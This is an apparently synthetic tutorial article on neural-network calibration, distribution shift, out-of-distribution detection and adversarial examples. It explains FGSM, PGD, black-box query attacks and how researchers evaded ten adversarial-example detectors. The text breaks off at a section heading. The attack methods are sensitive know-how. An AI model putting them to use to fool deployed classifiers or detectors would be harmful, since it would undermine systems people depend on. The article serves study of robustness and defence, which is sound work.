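# Adversarial examples, overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, and distribution shift

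## Confidence, calibration and inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one class on a fixed list. Most classifiers also output a confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and engineers build systems that act on that number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor.

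Such arrangements are safe only if confidence falls when errors become likely, and often it does not. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current image and language software, can assign near-total confidence to wrong answers on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Some of these inputs come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Others are adversarial examples, inputs that someone deliberately alters or builds to make a model fail.

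### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

and the confidence is the largest of these values. Suppose a network outputs logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now triple the logits to 6, 3 and 0. The answer is still cat, but its probability is 0.95. High confidence therefore means only that one logit is well ahead of the others, which can happen with or without good evidence in the image. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the logits by one constant.)

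The formula also has no output for "none of these". The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so a photograph of a mushroom still gets all of its probability divided among cat, dog and ship. This is true even if all three logits are unusually low, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

### What calibration promises

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives at 0.8, 80% are right. Guo and colleagues write this as

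$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $n$ test answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

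$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence and 80 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If those are all the answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.15. Adding 300 answers at 0.60 confidence, of which 180 are right, lowers the ECE to 0.0375, even though the model is just as overconfident on the first 100.

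Guo and colleagues found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 4 to 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. ECE is a rough measure, however. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that it depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased, and that a useless predictor can score well. For example, if 70% of all mail is legitimate, a filter that labels every message "legitimate, 0.70" is perfectly calibrated.

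The more serious limit lies in the definition. The probability in the formula is an average over one distribution of inputs, so it does not guarantee anything about a single input or about inputs from another distribution.

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still give the wrong confidence for every input. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 0.80 confidence, half on sharp photographs and half on blurred ones, and gets all 50 sharp ones and 30 of the blurred ones right. Its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but 0.80 is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) describes a partial remedy, calibration within groups that someone specifies in advance, which helps here only if that person thought of blur. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on finite data can verify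 calibration on individual inputs for a deterministic model when no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. Intuitively, each photograph appears once, with one label, and one label is not enough to tell whether the right probability was 0.6 or 1.

Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data share one distribution, and the guarantees in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) require independent samples from the distribution in question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other geographic data, broke this assumption by fitting a temperature on clean images and then measuring calibration on images with cloud corruption. For one model, the correction did not reduce the ECE, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

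A model can be well calibrated on ordinary inputs and still be confidently wrong on every input an attacker chooses. Suppose a model gives every answer with 0.99 confidence and is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who finds inputs from the other 1% and submits only those will get a wrong answer every time, still with 0.99 confidence. The original calibration measurement remains correct for ordinary inputs.

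### Kinds of shift

Distributions can differ in several ways, and a correction for one is generally wrong for another. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs and labels changes. The examples in the first three rows below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The term in the last row comes from *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2024 survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues.

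| What changes | Name | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of inputs | Covariate shift | $p(x)$ changes, $p(y \mid x)$ stays | Photographs of cats and dogs in training, cartoons in use |
| Class frequencies | Label shift | $p(y)$ changes, $p(x \mid y)$ stays | A disease spreads, its symptoms stay the same |
| Meaning of labels | Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ changes, $p(x)$ stays | Names for soft drinks vary across the United States |
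| The classes themselves | Semantic shift | Inputs arrive whose class is not on the list | A mushroom reaches a classifier of animals and vehicles |

Under label shift, a model's confidence can become badly wrong even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose half the people in a disease test's training data were ill, and the calibrated test outputs a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one person in twenty is ill where the test is used, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of even. Multiplying 19 by 1/19 gives even odds, so the correct probability is 0.50. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this correction as a shift in the log-odds, and argues from a similar example that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy. It also cites a result that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new distribution can recover most of the lost calibration.

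Covariate shift needs a different correction, which weights each training example by how much more common similar inputs are in use than they were in training. This fails for inputs that occur in use but had zero probability in training, because, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes, their weight would have to be infinite. No correction can work without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. In the chapter's example, the pictures stay the same but the correct label for every "cat" becomes "dog", and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

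An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for inputs whose true class is not among the classes the model can output. Within that narrower group, Karunanayake and colleagues separate near OOD from far OOD by how close the new class is to a known one. For a classifier of cars and trucks, a bus is near OOD and a handwritten digit is far OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect because they share most of their visible features with a known class.

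### Reading a detector's score

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector treats the model's low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one.

Suppose three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar input has the higher confidence in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. If an attacker pushes both unfamiliar inputs to 1.00, the AUROC falls to 0, because the detector now ranks the inputs it should flag as more familiar than all the others.

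AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so halving every score would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC also does not fix a threshold, so many papers add FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Under attack, both figures depend on the strength of the attack. A measured AUROC is then an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, while a certificate, a mathematical guarantee covering every permitted change to the input, gives a lower bound.

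### Adversarial examples as a constrained search

The standard definition starts from an input $x$ and a classifier $f$, and asks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice for images, no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget is meant to keep the right answer the same for a human viewer. A targeted attack is stricter because it requires $f(x + \delta)$ to equal a class the attacker has picked.

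With access to the network, the search can reuse the machinery of training. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the output misses the true label $y$. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

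$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change in each pixel value that raises the loss, and the attack changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. In the best-known demonstration from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent.

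These tiny steps add up because there are so many of them. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the average absolute weight is $m$, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the score moves by about 2.15. Adding that much to the dog logit in the earlier example would easily change the prediction from cat to dog. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Using a larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

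FGSM is quick and crude; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers aimed for speed and not for the smallest possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It usually begins at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and continues:

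$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\bigr),$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also built a defence on it, adversarial training, which chooses weights to minimise the loss after the attack has done its worst:

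$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Bigr].$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network still classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, a measure called robust accuracy. Every such figure depends on the attacks tried, because failing to find adversarial examples does not prove that none exist.

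To get past an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, an attacker can follow the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss.

### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its parameters and training data. Researchers assume this level of knowledge to test the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the replies, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

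An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still find adversarial examples. If the replies include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input, so publishing those scores makes the search easier. If the replies contain only labels, the attacker can search for the boundary between classes instead. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model and use full access to it to create adversarial examples, which often fool the real model too.

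Real attackers may not use optimisation to fool a classifier. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

People discussing "strange inputs" often conflate natural out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, slightly perturbed normal inputs, and perturbed OOD inputs. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference in *Better the Devil you Know* with mean confidences for models trained on CIFAR-10.

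| Input | Mean confidence | Is there a right answer on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, unmodified | 0.99 | Yes |
| Normal, slightly perturbed | 1.00 | Yes, and the model misses it |
| Natural OOD | 0.53 | No |
| OOD, perturbed | 1.00 | No, and the attacker picks the output |

Adversarial training addresses perturbed normal inputs, which have a correct label for the model to recover, although researchers dispute whether these inputs are outside the training distribution. Detectors address natural OOD inputs, where the only good response is to flag them. Neither defence addresses perturbed OOD inputs, because they have no correct label to train towards and the model's confidence on them looks like its confidence on ordinary photographs. Attackers also have more freedom with these inputs, since they can start from any image and the perturbation budget only limits how much they can change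 it.

Models can be overconfident on natural out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that no one has modified. In Sehwag and colleagues' illustration, confidence on unmodified OOD images averaged 0.53, while a ten-class model that assigned equal probability to every class would give each one 0.10.

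## Confident errors and the first warning signals, 2013 to 2017

By 2013 neural networks classified photographs well enough that researchers expected them to be stable, so that a change too small for a person to see would leave the answer alone. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that expectation and found it false. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

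$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within their allowed range. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until the network predicted $l$.

The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy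 to zero.

The errors also carried over between networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Adversarial examples built for one network made the other misclassify only 5.9% of the digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

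Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which could explain how a network does so well on test images yet misclassifies nearly identical ones. They compared these examples to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random from an interval is almost never rational, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Adversarial examples could likewise be so rare that no test set contains one and still lie next to nearly every test image. Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

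### The linear argument

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the pockets were unnecessary. In their view the trouble came from networks being too simple in shape, too close to a plain weighted sum. An attacker who changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the most damaging direction shifts such a sum, with weights $w_i$, by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With four pixels, weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the largest possible shift is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. The table shows how the largest shift grows with image size when $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and every weight has an absolute value of 0.01. The last column shows the typical shift when each pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. This typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values.

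| Image | Pixel values | Largest shift in score | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.027 |

The same arithmetic explains why the errors are so confident. Suppose a two-class model scores an image 4 points in favour of cat, which softmax converts to 98% confidence. A shift of 10.5 points towards dog leaves the image 6.5 points in favour of dog, with 99.8% confidence. A weighted sum has no built-in limit, so pushing further in the same direction raises the confidence of the wrong prediction.

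The growth in the table assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger, which training does not guarantee. It also assumes that the model is a weighted sum, which a deep network is not. Goodfellow and colleagues answered the second point by noting that engineers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Their evidence was that a single step computed from a linear approximation is enough to break deep networks. They also broke a linear model too simple to contain any pockets, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. After changes of 0.25 per pixel, it was wrong 99% of the time.

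Goodfellow and colleagues also had direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. When they moved a digit steadily along the gradient direction, the network's answer became wrong and stayed wrong over a long stretch. Isolated pockets would have made the answer switch repeatedly between right and wrong. The linear account also explains why different networks make the same mistake, since networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. On adversarial examples that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers conceded that the linear account did not explain every shared error.

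Radial basis function (RBF) networks did lower their confidence under attack. An RBF network compares an input with stored reference points and responds strongly only near one of them. The attack made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, so a confidence threshold would have caught most of them. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried could not fit their training data. Adversarial training, by contrast, cut one network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

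### High confidence in meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that show nothing at all, unlike an altered photograph of a lion, which still shows a lion. Networks nevertheless classified these images with near-certainty. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm that kept one champion image per class. At each step, the algorithm picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran it through the network. If the network's confidence in any class was higher than for that class's current champion, the new image replaced that champion. The search needed only the network's confidence scores, not its weights.

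Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the pixel encoding, each pixel has its own number, which starts out random and mutates separately. In the pattern encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation can change the whole image, and the images tend to have symmetry and repetition.

| Training data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
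|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel encoding did badly on most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but for 45 of them it produced images resembling television static that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence. Among the pattern images, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that evolution would produce recognisable objects. They argue that it did not because a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from the others. It can assign a class to a region of possible images far larger than the region that real examples occupy, and images deep inside the larger region can get high confidence without resembling anything.

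Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for such images and retraining the network. This failed on MNIST. They evolved new images against each retrained network, added them to the extra class and retrained, 15 times in all. Although the extra class grew to a quarter of the training set, they could still evolve meaningless images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, however, one round of retraining with 9,000 such images lowered the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

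That success was probably narrower than it appears from the figures. Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images with the same pattern encoding, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. The network had learned to detect the generator's style, and an attacker can use a different generator. Nguyen and colleagues also produced images by following the gradient instead of evolving them. These looked quite different, and the original network also classified them with 99.99% confidence.

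Goodfellow and colleagues showed that fooling a network didn't require evolved images. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, which assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They could train a network to reject all such noise, but it still failed to reject noise altered by one gradient step.

### Ranking inputs by confidence

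After these results, a confidence of 92.8% was little evidence that an image contained a digit. Confidence might still help distinguish digits from other images if real digits scored higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this idea in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using a simple rule that flagged any input for which the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

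The rule worked well at finding the networks' errors. Its AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average confidence of 86%, but right answers generally had higher confidence. Results on unfamiliar inputs varied more.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
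|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The noise row shows how relative confidence could be useful even when absolute confidence was misleading. A person who read "91%" would trust the answer, but a detector could still separate noise from digits because the digits usually scored even higher. The weblog row shows the limit of this method, as the detector did little better than guessing on weblog text, which closely resembles newspaper text.

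Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a baseline for others to beat, and beat it themselves on some tasks by adding a component that learned to reconstruct the input and to tell clean inputs from artificially distorted ones. On speech recordings with background noise or in another language, this component raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, so the network's inner layers contained information about unfamiliarity that was missing from the confidence score. Thresholding the confidence score alone remained the standard comparison for years. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still not trivial to beat.

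### Temperature scaling

A detector only needs confidence scores that rank inputs correctly, but weighing a model's confidence against the harm an error would do requires the scores themselves to be right. Guo and colleagues found that confidence scores had become less reliable in this sense as networks improved. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small five-layer network design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

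Guo and colleagues traced the problem to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence in those answers. Larger networks have more capacity to do this. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and with weaker penalties on large weights, but did not claim that any of these was the cause.

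Their repair was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose $T$ after training by minimising the loss on held-out validation data. In the earlier example, where tripling the logits raised the confidence in cat from 0.67 to 0.95, a temperature of 3 would bring it back to 0.67. The method never changes the model's answer, because dividing the logits by a positive constant leaves the same one largest.

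This one number cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible corrections did no better. Giving each class its own multiplier produced nearly equal multipliers, and mixing all the logits together overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE to 25.49%. The networks' overconfidence on ordinary test images was therefore close to a single error of scale, which is why one number could correct it.

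The method cannot identify unfamiliar images, though, because it applies the same $T$ to every input and sets that value using data like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common family of networks becomes highly confident far from its training data, which no fixed temperature can prevent. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections applied after training help less as distribution shift grows, and do harm in extreme cases. The method has lasted for data like the training data, and in October 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still recommended it as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

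### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used temperature for a different purpose, to detect out-of-distribution images. Their detector, ODIN, builds on the confidence threshold by applying an extreme temperature and slightly changing the input, without retraining the network.

The temperature was as high as 1,000, which would be useless for calibration because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal. It helps detection because it changes which inputs score higher. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar image gets 6, 3 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the dog photograph scores 0.73, because the logit for cat is almost as high as the one for dog, and the unfamiliar image scores 0.91. At 1,000, they score 0.3346 and 0.3340, so the order reverses.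 At a high temperature, the score depends on how far the top logit is above the average of the others, so a single other high logit matters much less. Liang and colleagues observed that familiar images often have a second high logit, since some classes look alike.

The change to the input is the fast gradient sign method run in the defender's favour. ODIN moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score $S$ of the class the network has already chosen:

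$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\bigr), \qquad \log S(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S(x; T) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\|_1.$$

The gain is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, as in the linear argument. Liang and colleagues found that the slopes are usually steeper at familiar images, so the push raises the scores of those images more and widens the gap between them and unfamiliar ones.

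With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and cropped ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar inputs, ODIN cut FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, from 34.7% with the plain threshold to 4.3%. The proportional reduction was smaller on harder problems. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and shrunken ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. Liang and colleagues also trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20, which were close to the known ones, as unfamiliar inputs. In that test, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

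For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues chose the detector's temperature and the size of the change made to each input using 1,000 images from that dataset. Someone running a real system doesn't have a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. They reported that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) still redesigned the input step so that it needs no unfamiliar data.

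### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Meanwhile, other groups were building detectors for adversarial examples, on the theory that an altered image must differ measurably from a natural one. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors from seven papers and bypassed them all.

They tested each detector against an attacker who does not know it exists and against a fully informed one, who searches for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector. A third attacker knows only how the defender built the detector, and so has to practise on a copy.

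When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors proved significantly weaker than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. One detector took its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of natural images. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it completely, with changes that remained invisible.

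Another of the ten detection methods came from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who had noticed that adversarial digits score unusually high on certain statistical components of the image. The pattern was real but came from the MNIST dataset, where digits sit in the middle of the frame and the border pixels are almost always zero. The attacks had slightly changed those border pixels. An attacker who changes only the other components avoids this pattern. Carlini and Wagner found no comparable difference on CIFAR-10.

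The strongest defence switched off random parts of the network and flagged images on which the answers varied. The first attack designed with knowledge of this defence failed. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images, and would have looked fairly secure if testing had stopped there. After the search was reformulated, 98% got through. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required changes about five times as large as those needed without it, but they were still too small to see.

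A high detection rate against an attacker who is unaware of the detector is misleading because it covers only the images that one search procedure finds. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph all cause an error within the perturbation budget, and a detector flags 990 of them. An attacker who uses the first one found will usually be caught, and the published detection rate will be about 99%. An attacker who knows about the detector will search for one of the other ten. If that search succeeds, the detection rate against that attacker is zero, even though the detector and classifier are the same.

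Carlini and Wagner therefore asked designers to attack their own detectors using the strongest known methods and full knowledge of how the detectors work, and to test on more than MNIST. They also asked designers to report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate, since a detector that flags nearly every input will also catch nearly every attack.

The confidence threshold and ODIN were originally tested on unfamiliar images, text, speech and random noise that nobody had altered to raise the model's confidence. When Sehwag and colleagues altered unfamiliar images in this way in 2019, ODIN missed 97.4% of them in one test.

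## Why networks become certain far from their data, from 2018

By 2018 researchers had many examples of networks giving near-certain answers to noise and meaningless patterns, but they did not know whether better training would fix the problem. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary training cannot fix it for ReLU networks, the most common kind at the time. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

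### The theorem and its proof

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input through and outputting zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's input values plus a constant, so the whole network is a single affine function.

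A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function. The regions are polytopes, shapes with flat faces, and some extend to infinity. They are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot keep changing regions forever. With only finitely many regions, it would eventually have to re-enter one it had left, and convexity rules that out. Beyond some distance, the ray therefore stays in one region, where the logits are

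$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x - (a_k - a_l)}}.$$

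Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Hein and colleagues assume that no region has two identical rows in $V$, so a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing a tie. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this assumption.

For example, suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the logits in the outer region are $2x$ for cat and $1 - x$ for dog. The gap between the logits is $3x - 1$. The last column gives the confidence at a temperature of 2, which halves the logits.

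| $x$ | Logits | Gap | Confidence in cat | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6 and −2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 12 and −5 | 17 | 0.99999996 | 0.9998 |

With temperature scaling, the network still becomes certain, but at a larger $x$. At a temperature of 1,000, the highest that ODIN used, the confidence reaches 0.9997 at an $x$ of about 2,667. ODIN has a further weakness here because it first moves the input in the direction that raises confidence.

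Far from the data, confidence also stops indicating distance. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that once confidence is near 1, an input ten times further from the class boundary gets practically the same score. In the example, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 at both $x = 20$ and $x = 200$, so no confidence threshold can separate the two.

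### Radial basis networks

Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network becomes uncertain far from its stored reference points. With the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as reference points, its logits are

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the response fades with distance. Far from every training point, all the terms are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

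The theorem specifies how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$, of $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$. Every class probability is within $\eta$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\eta)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, no class gets a probability above 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64. But RBF networks are hard to make accurate, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found.

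### Bounded images and ordinary shifts

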